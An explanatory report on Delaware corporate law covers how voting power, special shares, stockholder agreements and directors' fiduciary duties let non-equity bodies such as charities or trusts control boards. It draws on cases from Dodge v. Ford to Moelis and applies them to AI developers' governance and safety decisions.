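# Fiduciary duties and board votes for people who own no stake in the company

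## Who decides what: shareholders, directors and classes of stock

A corporation is a business that the law treats as a legal person, separate from the people who put money into it. Those people receive shares of its stock and become its shareholders (Delaware's statute calls them stockholders). Shareholders usually have a claim on the profits and a vote in choosing the board of directors, which runs the company or appoints the executives who do. Workers, customers and the public may gain or lose a great deal from what the company does but ordinarily have no say in who sits on the board. Lawyers and economists call them stakeholders. The narrower term "non-equity stakeholder" here means a person or body that has no financial share in the company's profits but is affected by the company or holds some power in it.

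The law of the state where a company incorporates governs its internal affairs, wherever it does business. Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, where a specialised court, the Court of Chancery, hears disputes between shareholders and directors. The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies with unusual boards. A nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of Anthropic's directors. The strength of these arrangements depends first on the Delaware General Corporation Law (DGCL), the state's corporate statute.

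### What directors decide and what shareholders decide

Under section 141(a) of the Delaware Code, in the *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages the company's business and affairs, or directs others who do, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. The charter, or certificate of incorporation, is the founding document that the company files with the state. Directors must be human beings but need not own any stock. A majority of the board's seats is a quorum, and a majority of the directors present can make a decision, unless the charter or the bylaws (the company's internal rules) require more.

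Shareholders cannot order the company to launch or delay a product or to dismiss the chief executive, because those are board decisions. Directors make them under fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act with care and loyalty for someone else's benefit. Shareholders can replace the directors and approve or reject a short list of fundamental changes.

| Decision | Who starts it | What it takes |
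|---|---|---|
| Electing directors (section 216) | The company, at its annual meeting | A plurality: the candidates with the most votes win |
| Removing directors (141(k)) | Shareholders | A majority of the shares entitled to vote in an election of directors |
| Amending the charter (242) | The board, by a resolution that calls the change advisable | A majority of the outstanding voting stock, plus a majority of any class with a separate vote |
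| Merging with another company (251) | The board, by approving a merger agreement | A majority of the outstanding voting stock |
| Selling all or substantially all the assets (271) | The board | A majority of the outstanding voting stock |
| Dissolving the company (275) | A majority of the whole board | A majority of the outstanding voting stock; or, without the board, the written consent of every shareholder entitled to vote |

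"Outstanding" stock means every share in issue, whether or not its holder attends the meeting. Suppose a company has 1,000 voting shares and the holders of 600 attend. If three candidates for one seat receive 210, 200 and 190 votes, the one with 210 wins with the votes of about a fifth of all the shares. A merger on the same agenda needs 501 votes, a majority of the outstanding shares. Not attending has the same effect as voting against the merger, which fails even if 500 of the 600 shares present favour it.

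Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, shareholders vote on an amendment only after the board has adopted it and put it to them. The same order applies to mergers under the Code's *Merger, Consolidation or Conversion* and to selling the business under its *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up*. Shareholders who want a merger that the board opposes therefore have to replace the board first.

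Some large transactions do not need a shareholder vote. A company that survives a merger with its charter and existing shares unchanged does not need one if it issues new common shares equal to no more than 20% of the number outstanding just before the merger. A company can also mortgage its property without a shareholder vote, unless its charter requires one.

The Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter protects shareholders' power to replace directors when a board puts off an election. Any shareholder or director can ask the Court of Chancery to order an annual meeting if the company has not held one within 30 days after the date set for it, or has gone 13 months without one when no date was set. Shareholders can usually remove directors between elections without cause. If the board is staggered, so that only some seats come up for election each year, they can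 remove a director only for cause unless the charter provides otherwise.

### How votes attach to stock

Under section 212(a) of the Delaware Code, each share carries one vote unless the charter sets a different number. Nearly every unusual arrangement of power in a Delaware company relies on that exception. Section 151, in the Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter, lets a company issue classes of stock with full, limited or no voting rights, and vary the dividends and other rights of each class. Under section 102(a)(4), the charter sets out the classes and their powers. The charter can also authorise the board in advance to create new classes by resolution.

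Founders commonly use these provisions to keep control after selling most of the company. If 1,000 investor shares carry one vote each and 100 founder shares carry 20 each, the founders hold 2,000 of the 3,000 votes. The founders can then fill every board seat in an election where all the shares vote together.

Section 141(d) lets the charter give one class of stock the right to elect a certain number of directors by itself. The charter can also give some directors more votes than others in board decisions, so that one director with three votes outvotes two colleagues with one vote each. Control of the board therefore need not depend on how much money anyone has invested.

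A class's rights may depend on events outside the company. Section 151(a) allows the charter to tie voting power to any ascertainable fact, including a decision by "any person or body", as long as the charter clearly states how that fact changes the rights. For example, a charter could let a class elect a majority of the board if an outside panel finds that the company has broken a stated commitment. The panel would need no stock and cast no votes, but its finding would shift voting power from one group of shareholders to another.

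### Creditors, and why everyone else needs a share

Section 221 of the statute lets a charter give votes to one group of people who own no stock, the holders of bonds, debentures (a form of company debt) "or other obligations" that the company issues. The charter can let them vote on the company's affairs and inspect its books, and can treat their bonds as shares wherever the statute calls for a shareholder vote. It can also take away every vote the shareholders have except the class vote that section 242(b)(2) guarantees when a charter amendment would harm their class.

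No similar section exists for workers, customers, charities or governments. A worker owed wages is a creditor in the everyday sense, but it would be a stretch to call wages an obligation that the company has "issued". Under section 219(c), the stock ledger, which records who holds which shares, is the only evidence of who may vote at a shareholders' meeting. Someone not listed in it can vote only on behalf of someone who is.

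Someone who owns no stock can vote by proxy, which is an authority to vote another person's shares. A proxy lapses after three years unless it specifies a longer period, and the shareholder can normally revoke it. A voting trust is more durable. Shareholders transfer their stock to a trustee, the company records the shares in the trustee's name, and the trustee votes them for as long as the agreement runs. The trustee may have no money in the company, and has the voting power only because shareholders chose to give it up temporarily.

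Section 141(a) also allows the charter to transfer powers of the board to anyone it names. For example, a charter could give decisions on product safety to an outside council whose members own no stock. The council would hold real power, along with the duties that the statute attaches to that power. But the board could propose a charter amendment abolishing the council, and the shareholders could approve it. The council would have no vote under section 242, because only holders of stock (or of bonds to which the charter has given votes) can vote on amendments. It could block the amendment only if the charter separately required its consent.

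A share solves both problems, since it puts the holder on the ledger and brings a class vote against harmful amendments. The share can also cost the holder almost nothing. Section 152 lets a company issue stock in return for "any benefit to the corporation", and the directors' judgment of what that benefit is worth is conclusive unless there is actual fraud. Section 151 does not require a voting share to pay dividends. A company that wants a charity or a group of trustees to choose directors can therefore give them a single share with votes and no economic rights. Under section 217, trustees and others who hold stock as fiduciaries may vote it.

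### A worked example

A hypothetical company has five directors. Its charter creates 1,000 ordinary shares, which together elect two directors, and one special share, which elects three. A charity holds the special share. The charity receives no dividends, would get nothing if the company closed, and has no other votes except those the statute guarantees.

At each annual meeting the charity fills three seats with a single vote. It can remove any of those three directors without cause, and the ordinary shareholders cannot, because section 141(k) reserves that power to the class that elected the director. If one of the three resigns, the other two choose the replacement, unless the charter or bylaws set another method. The three make a quorum by themselves and can outvote the ordinary shareholders' two directors, so they can replace the chief executive or hold back a product that those two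 want to sell. As a registered shareholder, the charity may also ask to inspect board minutes if it can show a proper purpose related to its interest as a shareholder.

The charity cannot, however, give its directors orders, since they owe their duties to the company and its shareholders and have to use their own judgment. It can only replace them. It cannot sell the company either, because after its directors approve a sale, the holders of 501 ordinary shares must also agree. The ordinary shareholders likewise need the board's approval for a sale or merger, so each side can block one.

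Two gaps are easier to miss. First, the class protection in section 141(k) covers removal without cause, but the general rule seems to apply to removal with cause. If so, the holders of 501 of the company's 1,001 shares could remove one of the charity's directors for serious misconduct, although the charity's side would still choose the successor. Second, a company can dissolve without any action by its board if every shareholder entitled to vote consents in writing, and the special share in this example has no vote on dissolution. The holders of all 1,000 ordinary shares could therefore end the company and the charity's power with it. Unanimous consent is unrealistic with thousands of investors but a serious possibility with three or four, so a careful charter would also give the special share a vote on dissolution.

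#### How the special share could lose its power

Suppose the ordinary shareholders want to amend the charter so that they elect all five directors. The amendment must pass three votes. First, a majority of the board must propose it, and the charity chose three of the five directors. Then at least 501 ordinary shares must vote in favour. Finally, because the amendment would adversely change the powers of the special share, section 242(b)(2) gives that class its own vote, and the charity's single share is the whole class. The charity can therefore block the amendment even if all five directors and every ordinary shareholder support it.

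The charity does not have the same protection in a merger. Section 251 lets a merger agreement rewrite the surviving company's entire charter, and it requires a majority of the outstanding voting stock but no separate vote by a class that loses by the merger. So if one of the charity's three directors sides with the two elected by the ordinary shareholders, the board can approve a merger that abolishes the special share, and 501 ordinary votes are then enough to adopt it. The charity could remove that director in time and hope the new majority calls off the merger, but this works only if the agreement lets the board withdraw. A charter clause that requires the charity's consent to any merger is a better defence.

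An amendment could also dilute the charity's control more subtly, by adding ten seats for the ordinary shareholders to fill. The special share would still elect three directors, but out of fifteen. One can argue that its own powers have not changed, so the charity has no class vote. The charity's directors would have to propose such an amendment, so the danger is again that one of them changes sides. A charter that lets the special share elect "a majority of the directors" prevents this dilution, but one that specifies "three directors" may not.

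The founders can also write an end to the special share's power into the original charter. Section 151(a) allows voting rights to depend on outside events, so the charter might provide that the special share loses its seats once the holders of 850 ordinary shares demand it. That would require no amendment, so the charity would get no class vote. Judging how durable a special share is therefore means checking for such clauses as well as counting its seats. Supermajority terms can instead make a protection harder to remove. If the charter requires the votes of 800 ordinary shares for a merger, removing that rule also takes 800 votes under section 242(b)(4).

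### Contracts that tie the board's hands

All of this is done through the charter, which shareholders vote to change and anyone can read. Companies have long wanted to use private contracts instead, as a quicker way to promise a founder or a large investor control over certain decisions. Whether section 141(a) allows such contracts became a pressing question in a case about Moelis & Company, an investment bank.

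When the bank sold shares to the public in 2014, it signed an agreement with its founder and chief executive, Ken Moelis. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Controversial Moelis Decision*, the agreement gave him approval rights over most company decisions. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery in Moelis Stockholder-Agreement Dispute*, from the law firm Akin, reports that he also had voting control at the time through shares with extra votes, and that the prospectus had disclosed the agreement. A pension fund for firefighters in West Palm Beach, a shareholder since 2014, sued in March 2023. In February 2024 the Court of Chancery held the approval rights void. Section 141(a) allows exceptions to management by the board if the statute or the charter provides for them, but Moelis's rights were only in a contract.

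Delaware's legislature answered within months. Section 122(18), in the Delaware Code's *Powers* subchapter, allows a company to make such contracts "notwithstanding" section 141(a). The company can promise not to take certain actions, or to take them only with the consent of named people or bodies. Its board decides what the company must receive in return. A contract term is unenforceable if it conflicts with the charter or would break Delaware law if written into the charter. A term is not unenforceable merely because the statute gives the decision to the board.

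A charter amendment needs the shareholders' votes, but a contract under section 122(18) needs only the board's. In the invented company, the charity's three directors could close the merger gap by signing an agreement that makes every merger subject to the charity's consent, without asking the ordinary shareholders. They would risk a lawsuit claiming that they had put the charity ahead of the company, because section 122(18) removes the objection based on section 141(a) but does not release directors from their fiduciary duties.

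The new section gives people outside the company limited power. The other party to the contract must be a current or prospective shareholder, or someone who owns shares through an intermediary. The contract can give consent rights to other "persons or bodies", so an investor could insist that the company get a university panel's approval before it sells a certain technology. But unless the contract gives the panel rights of its own, only the investor can enforce that promise, and the investor and the company may be free to drop it.

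The Moelis case ended on 20 January 2026, when the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the 2024 ruling on the ground of laches, the rule that a court will not hear a claim after unreasonable delay. The fund's claim dated from 2014, and the fund had waited nearly nine years to sue, when the comparable time limit was three. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026) summarises the opinion, which Justice Gary Traynor wrote.

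To reach that result, the court had to decide whether the founder's rights were void or only voidable, because delay is no defence for an act that is void from the start. *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund* (O'Connell and Lagoumis, 2026) explains that the test is whether the company had any lawful means of doing the same thing, whatever method it actually used. Under Section 141(a), it could have granted the rights in its charter. The rights were therefore at most voidable, and the fund had sued too late.

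The Delaware Supreme Court expressly declined to decide whether the Moelis agreement violated section 141(a), as Kister notes in *Delaware Supreme Court Reins In Moelis on Procedure, Not Policy*. It also made no substantive ruling on the 2024 amendment, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026). Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026) predicts that challenges to the validity of such agreements will become harder in practice. The prediction seems sound for anyone who buys shares years after the company signed, because the time to object may have run out by then, even if the agreement was disclosed in the prospectus and the buyer had no earlier chance to sue.

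## Whom directors serve and who can sue them: court rulings from 1919 to 2026

Delaware's statute sets out how directors are chosen, but judges have made most of the rules on whose interests directors must serve. A charity that fills three of five board seats, as in the worked example above, gains much less if the law requires its directors to put the other shareholders' profits first. Those directors would also need to know who could sue them for holding back a profitable product or releasing a dangerous one.

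### Care, loyalty and good faith

Directors of a Delaware company owe two fiduciary duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves adequately before they decide, and courts find a breach only when directors are grossly negligent. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the interests of the company and its shareholders ahead of their own and anyone else's. Loyalty includes good faith, so a director can breach it without profiting, by deliberately pursuing some end other than the company's good or by knowingly ignoring a duty.

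These duties describe how directors should behave. Courts use separate tests to decide whether a director has failed to do so. *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024), a Court of Chancery opinion, explains this distinction and then applies it.

| Test | When a court applies it | What it takes to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Business judgment rule | The directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal interest in the decision | A rational person could have thought that the decision served the company |
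| Enhanced scrutiny | The board resists a takeover or sells control of the company | The directors show that they had proper reasons and acted within a reasonable range |
| Entire fairness | Most of the board has a conflict of interest, or a controlling shareholder stands on both sides of a deal | The defendants prove that the process and the price were fair |

The business judgment rule is a presumption that the person suing must rebut with facts, and most lawsuits over ordinary business decisions fail at this point. Section 102(b)(7) of the Delaware Code also allows a company's charter to excuse directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Most public companies have such a clause, so shareholders who want money from a director usually have to prove something worse than carelessness.

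### Profit as the end, from Ford to craigslist

In 1916 the Ford Motor Company stopped paying special dividends, although it held more than $50 million in cash and bonds. Henry Ford, who owned 58% of the stock, wanted to spend the money on a bigger factory and to sell cars more cheaply. John and Horace Dodge, who owned 10% and made cars of their own, sued. At the trial, a lawyer read Ford a statement that the company should not make "such awful profits on our cars" and that lower prices would mean more cars and more jobs. Ford confirmed that the statement was his (testimony reproduced in Kawaguchi 2014).

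In Dodge v. Ford Motor Co. (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that a business corporation exists primarily for its shareholders' profit. Directors could choose how to pursue profit but could not replace it with another goal. The court ordered the company to pay about $19 million in dividends. It let the company build its new factory because it thought judges were poorly placed to second-guess expansion plans. Henry Ford lost on the dividend largely because he had given a reason other than profit for withholding it.

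Delaware's courts, which are not bound by Michigan rulings, faced the question in the takeover battles of the 1980s. In *Unocal* (1985), Mesa Petroleum offered $54 a share in cash for enough stock to reach 51% of Unocal, an oil company. It planned to pay for the rest in junk bonds with the same nominal value, so shareholders had a reason to sell early even if they thought $54 was too low. Unocal's board responded that if Mesa reached 51%, the company would exchange everyone else's shares for debt with a face value of $72 a share. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld this defence. It also created a stricter test for takeover defences, called enhanced scrutiny, because directors who fight off a bidder may only be protecting their own positions. The court added that directors could consider a bid's effect on creditors, customers, employees and perhaps the wider community.

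*Revlon* (1986) limited directors' freedom to favor groups other than shareholders. While resisting a bid from Pantry Pride, the cosmetics company Revlon had bought back 10 million shares with notes, a form of debt, which then fell in value. The board accepted $57.25 a share from the private equity firm Forstmann Little over Pantry Pride's $56.25, partly because Forstmann promised to support the price of the notes. The deal's terms made it hard for Pantry Pride to bid again, though it had announced that it would top any Forstmann offer. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors had breached their duty of loyalty. A board may look after other groups when shareholders benefit too, and a company that treats its creditors well may borrow more cheaply later. But Revlon was about to be sold for cash, so its shareholders would not benefit from cheaper borrowing, and the directors' remaining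 task was to get the best price.

The clearest modern statement comes from Chandler (2010), in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, a case about the classifieds site craigslist. The site charged only for job ads in certain cities and apartment listings in New York. Its founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, James Buckmaster, together owned almost 72% of the company. eBay owned the other 28.4%, which it had bought in 2004 in a $32 million deal that gave Newmark and Buckmaster $8 million each. In 2007 eBay launched a competing site, as its agreement with craigslist allowed, and then refused to sell its stake.

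Newmark and Buckmaster, acting as directors, retaliated on 1 January 2008. They adopted a rights plan, or "poison pill", which restricted eBay from buying more shares and made its existing ones harder to sell. They staggered the board's elections, so that eBay no longer had enough votes to elect a director on its own. They also offered new shares to any shareholders who gave craigslist the first right to buy their stock. eBay declined, and its stake fell to 24.9%.

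The two men argued that the rights plan would protect craigslist's culture of public service after their deaths, when their heirs might sell to eBay. After a nine-day trial, Chandler, who then headed the Court of Chancery, found that the men had really wanted to punish eBay and had not shown that the culture raised the company's value. He also ruled that directors cannot use a rights plan to defend a policy that openly rejects making money for shareholders, writing that "the 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that." He cancelled the rights plan and the share offer but let the staggered board stand.

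The defendants had relied on a 1989 ruling that let the board of Time, the magazine publisher, resist a takeover bid partly to protect its journalistic culture. Chandler replied that protecting culture must eventually bring value to shareholders, and that the court in *Time* had not treated culture as an end in itself.

eBay's victory was limited. The court did not order craigslist to sell advertising space, and Newmark and Buckmaster could keep running the site as they liked while they held the majority. Chandler also observed that nobody could have objected if they had been the only shareholders affected. A founder who wants a company to put something above profit is therefore in a much stronger legal position before taking outside investors' money than after.

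### How directors can justify spending on safety

Under the business judgment rule, according to Chandler, courts will not question a rational judgment that a charitable gift, higher wages or a certain culture ultimately benefits shareholders. The same reasoning would apply if an AI company's board delayed a model for six months, losing $2 billion in sales, because its engineers feared that criminals could use it. The directors might reasonably think that a serious accident would bring lawsuits, drive away customers and provoke harsher regulation. They need not prove that the delay is likely to pay for itself. If they have informed themselves, have no personal stake in the delay and honestly hold that view, a court should leave the decision alone.

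Delaware's emphasis on the long term helps them. Laster reasons that a share is a permanent investment in a company with no planned end, so directors should focus on its long-term value. A short-term fall in profit is not evidence of disloyalty.

The protection weakens if the board gives a different reason for the same delay. Directors who record that the delay will leave shareholders permanently worse off, and that they are ordering it for humanity's sake, are in Henry Ford's position. A careful lawyer for an ordinary company will therefore make sure the minutes mention long-run value. That explanation has to be sincere, since a pretext would be bad faith, but a shareholder would struggle to prove what the directors privately thought. A company can also change the duty itself by becoming a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against other interests.

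The long-run argument does not apply to a cash sale. Suppose the board of an ordinary company receives two cash offers and prefers the lower one because that bidder has a better safety record. The shareholders will own nothing after the sale, so they cannot gain from the buyer's caution. *Revlon* would require the directors to accept the higher offer, unless they had reason to doubt that the bidder could complete the purchase.

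Under the business judgment rule, courts also defer to a board that studies the same warning from its engineers and decides to release the model. The rule therefore lets directors spend on safety, but nobody can use it to make them do so.

### Directors serve all the shareholders, whoever elected them

Investors who appoint a director often expect that director to look after their interests, but Delaware law forbids this when those interests conflict with the company's. The leading example is *Trados* (2013). Venture capital funds held preferred stock in Trados, a software company, which entitled them to be paid before the ordinary shareholders if the company was sold. Their representatives on the board supported a sale for $60 million. After bonuses for management, all the money went to the preferred shareholders, and the ordinary shareholders got nothing. The Court of Chancery made the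 directors prove that the sale was fair. They succeeded only because the ordinary shares had been worth nothing before the sale.

Laster, who also decided *Trados*, explains that the company must honour a preferred stockholder's special rights as it would a contract, but directors owe no fiduciary duty to increase the value of those rights. Directors owe loyalty to the shareholders as owners of what is left after the company has paid everyone else. The charity's special share in the worked example has no claim on what is left. Unless the charter provides otherwise, the charity's three directors must therefore work for the financial benefit of the holders of the 1,000 ordinary shares, who did not elect them.

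*McRitchie* tested whether shareholders could use this duty to protect the wider economy. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, pointed out that most of the company's public shareholders were institutions with stakes in many companies. Such investors depend on the whole economy more than on any one company. If a Meta product earned the company $1 billion but cost other businesses $3 billion, a fund that owned 1% of every company would gain $10 million and lose $30 million. McRitchie therefore argued that Meta's directors had to consider the damage its products did elsewhere. He cited reports that Instagram worsened body image for one in three teenage girls, and compared Meta's $5 billion of safety spending with the $44 billion it used to buy back its own shares in 2021.

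Laster accepted these allegations as true, as a judge must at that stage, and still dismissed the case on 30 April 2024. No earlier Delaware ruling had expressly rejected McRitchie's theory, so he relied on how courts had treated shareholders with other interests. Many of Revlon's noteholders were probably still shareholders, yet its directors could not favour them as noteholders. When a company dismissed a chief executive who also held 15% of its stock, its majority shareholders owed him duties as a shareholder but not as an employee. Laster concluded that directors likewise owe Meta's shareholders a duty only as owners of Meta.

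Laster called the harm that companies do to others McRitchie's strongest argument and a serious concern. His reply was partly practical. If Delaware tried to regulate pollution or social media through directors' duties, companies could reincorporate in other states. He also discussed an objection from the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock that an investor who owns every competitor in a market would profit if they all produced less and charged more, so directors who served such investors might hurt the public. This is a good objection to requiring directors to serve investors' whole portfolios, but it doesn't address the narrower worry that a single company's product could do damage on a scale that its own share price would never reflect.

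Laster thought that founders who agree with McRitchie could write a charter that limits the company's purpose, restricts the board's powers or states directly whom the directors must benefit. His wording is tentative because Meta's charter contained no such clause for him to interpret.

### Who can bring a claim

Standing, the right to bring a claim to court, depends on who suffered the harm. When directors damage the company, the claim belongs to the company, and the board normally decides whether to pursue it. Boards rarely sue their own members, so the law lets a shareholder bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf. The shareholder must first ask the board to act or give specific reasons why at least half the directors could not consider the request impartially. Any damages normally go to the company. A shareholder who suffers a separate harm, as eBay did when its stake shrank,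 can sue directly and keep the compensation.

In *Gheewalla* (2007), a nonprofit that had a radio spectrum contract with Clearwire sued some of the company's directors, arguing that directors of a company in or near insolvency owe duties to its creditors. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected the claim. It said that directors of a solvent company, even one close to failure, owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, and that creditors have whatever protection their contracts give them.

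Insolvency gives creditors standing to bring a derivative suit, but they still cannot claim that the directors owed a duty to them. Laster illustrates why they gain standing with a company worth $100 that owes $70, which leaves $30 for shareholders. If its value falls to $60, the shareholders have nothing and the last creditors in line receive only part of what they are owed. Those creditors now lose when directors waste the company's money, so they may sue for the company's losses.

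Customers, suppliers and employees cannot enforce the directors' fiduciary duties, and neither can regulators or people injured by a product. Injured people can sue the company for their injuries, and regulators can fine it. Anyone who wants a court to examine how a board handled a danger to the public therefore needs a shareholder to sue, and the suit has to present the danger as a loss to the company.

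### When directors ignore a danger

Shareholders have had some success with that approach through oversight liability, which began with a settlement in 1996. Caremark, a healthcare company, had paid about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of illegally paying doctors who referred patients to it. Chancellor William Allen approved the settlement of the shareholders' suit and wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings such problems to their attention. He warned that a claim for failing to do so was possibly the hardest in corporate law to win.

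In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's idea and treated a failure of oversight as disloyalty, which no charter clause can excuse. Directors are liable if they made no effort to set up a reporting system, or if they had one and consciously ignored its warnings. Either way, the shareholder must show that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty.

For years almost every such claim failed, but *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) improved plaintiffs' chances. Blue Bell Creameries, which made only ice cream, had a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. The company recalled all its products, laid off over a third of its workers and nearly ran out of cash. According to the complaint, its board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no process for managers to report on it. Blue Bell answered that it had followed food safety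 regulations. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the suit to proceed, holding that this described the managers' work and did not show that the board itself had tried to monitor a risk central to the company's survival.

The *Boeing* ruling of September 2021 applied the same approach to aircraft. Two 737 MAX airliners had crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and that after the first crash the directors treated it mainly as a public relations problem. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let the claims against the directors go ahead. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid to Boeing. The victims' families received none of this money, because the suit was over Boeing's losses, not theirs. No court found the directors liable in either case, since both rulings came at an early stage,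 when judges assume that the allegations are true.

Whether directors who ignored warnings about a dangerous AI model would face oversight liability depends largely on what "ignored" means. If the company sells little except AI models and its board never set up a way to hear from the safety staff, the case would look like Blue Bell's. If the warnings reached the directors and the minutes show no discussion or response, it would look like Boeing's. But if the directors heard the warnings, questioned the people who gave them and approved the release anyway, a claim would probably fail even if disaster followed. Oversight liability punishes directors for not paying attention, not for honestly deciding to take a risk.

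Oversight claims also depend on the law that applies to the model, because courts have been much more willing to allow them over illegal conduct than over commercial risks that turned out badly. In 2009, the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors failed to monitor its exposure to bad mortgages. Frontier AI models are subject to few safety rules, unlike ice cream and airliners, which have detailed ones. But California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents. A board that knew its company was breaking those rules would face a serious risk of liability. As Laster explains, directors cannot loyally choose to break the law for profit, even if the fine would cost less than compliance.

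Finally, the company itself must suffer a loss. A model that helped a criminal hurt thousands of people might cost its developer little if nobody could trace the harm to the model or hold the developer responsible. Shareholders also normally bring oversight suits after the accident. Fear of a suit may make a board more attentive, but shareholders have no obvious way to use *Caremark* to stop a release before it happens.

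### When a shareholder owes duties too

Shareholders can usually vote purely in their own interest. A controlling shareholder has less freedom, because its votes can decide what happens to everyone else's investment. In *Sears Hometown* (2024), the investor Edward Lampert controlled a retail company whose directors planned to liquidate one of its two main businesses. Lampert thought this would destroy value, so he used his votes to remove two directors and change the bylaws to make a liquidation much harder to approve. He then bought out the other shareholders.

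Laster, who also decided this case, held that Lampert owed duties when he used his votes to change the company's course. A controller in that position must not harm the company or the other shareholders knowingly or through gross negligence. Lampert met this standard because he had acted in good faith on a reasonable view of the plan. But he had paid too little in the buyout and owed the former shareholders about $18 million. A controller still does not have to sell its shares or vote for a change it dislikes.

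In March 2025, Delaware's legislature amended section 144 of the Delaware Code through SB 21 and defined a controlling shareholder for the first time. The definition covers anyone with a majority of the votes in the election of directors generally, or in the election of directors who hold a majority of the board's votes. It also covers anyone with a right, by contract or otherwise, to have nominees of its choice fill a majority of the seats. Anyone else qualifies only by holding at least a third of the votes and enough managerial authority to have the practical power of a majority holder. Judges had previously found that some shareholders with smaller stakes had control.

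The amendments also made it easier to protect a deal between a company and its controller. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) traces them to concern over rulings such as *Match Group*, which had extended entire fairness review to more of these deals. Under section 144, informed approval by either a committee of disinterested directors or a majority of the votes cast by disinterested shareholders now protects most of these deals. If the controller is buying out the other shareholders of a public company, the deal needs both approvals for this protection. A deal without the required approvals can still stand if it is fair. Under the section, a director does not count as biased merely because an interested party nominated or elected them.

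Shareholders challenged the new law in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld it on 27 February 2026. Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* reports that the court found the law's protections do not unconstitutionally take away the Court of Chancery's powers, and that the legislature could apply them to claims that had already arisen. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) notes an exception for lawsuits already pending on 17 February 2025, the day the bill was introduced. If a deal meets the law's conditions, directors and officers face neither damages nor a court order undoing it. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) confirms that this protection extends to controlling shareholders.

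The charity in the worked example fits the definition because its single share elects most of the board. If the company agreed to pay the charity for research, the charity would be wise to have disinterested directors or the ordinary shareholders approve the agreement. It is harder to say whether the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board also fits the definition.

The charity faces a different risk when it votes, for example to replace one of its directors and so stop the release of a profitable AI model. The 2025 amendments protect controlling shareholders from damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty, so the duty not to knowingly harm the other shareholders seems to survive. If the charity believed that the release would end in disaster for the company, it would have much the same defence as Lampert. Its position would be far weaker if it had written to the ordinary shareholders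 that it was stopping the release even though the release would make them richer.

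## Votes and protections for people who own no shares, from 1951 to 2025

A Delaware company's charter can let a charity with no money in the company elect most of its directors, but very few companies have done this. Votes nearly always belong to shareholders, usually in proportion to how many shares they own. Any proposal to give votes to outsiders has to answer the serious economic argument for this arrangement.

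### Why votes usually follow the money

Easterbrook and Fischel (1983) gave the classic version of the argument in *Voting in Corporate Law*. Contracts fix in advance what a company owes its workers, suppliers and lenders, and shareholders receive whatever remains. Shareholders therefore get most of the gain if a good decision adds $10 million to profit, and they usually bear the loss if a bad one wastes $10 million. No contract can cover every decision a company will face, so someone needs the power to make the remaining decisions, and shareholders have the strongest financial reason to use that power well.

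The same reasoning favours giving each share one vote. Suppose a deal would cost a company $100 million but bring one of its voters $5 million on the side. A voter who owns 60% of the stock would lose $60 million and refuse. A voter with 60% of the votes but only 2% of the stock would lose $2 million, gain $5 million and accept.

Easterbrook and Fischel also thought a single group with similar aims would decide more consistently than several groups with conflicting aims. Most shareholders want a higher share price. Directors who answered equally to workers and customers might approve a wage rise at one meeting and a price cut at the next, then find that the company could not afford both.

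The argument weakens when a company is close to insolvency, because lenders then bear the losses from mistakes. Delaware's rule that a charter may give votes to bondholders is consistent with this. Critics add that other people's incomes also depend on how the company does. An engineer who has spent ten years learning one company's systems loses much of the value of that knowledge if the company fails, while many shareholders own tiny stakes in thousands of companies and have little reason to study any of them.

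### Votes without exposure

Hu and Black (2006), in *The New Vote Buying*, described how investors had learned to separate votes from financial risk. An investor can borrow shares just before the date that determines who may vote, cast the votes and return the shares. An investor can also buy shares along with a derivative contract that pays out if their price falls. The investor then keeps the votes without a financial stake in the price. Hu and Black called this "empty voting". They thought it threatened takeovers and managers' authority as well as good decisions. Takeovers discipline managers because a bidder who buys shares also gets the votes, and managers' authority rests partly on the board's election by the company's economic owners.

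In 2004, the drug company Mylan agreed to buy King Pharmaceuticals for about $4 billion. Perry, a hedge fund, owned King shares and would profit if the purchase went through. It bought almost 10% of Mylan and used derivatives to cancel out its exposure to Mylan's share price. Perry could then vote for the purchase without losing money if Mylan overpaid. The companies abandoned the deal before Mylan's shareholders voted.

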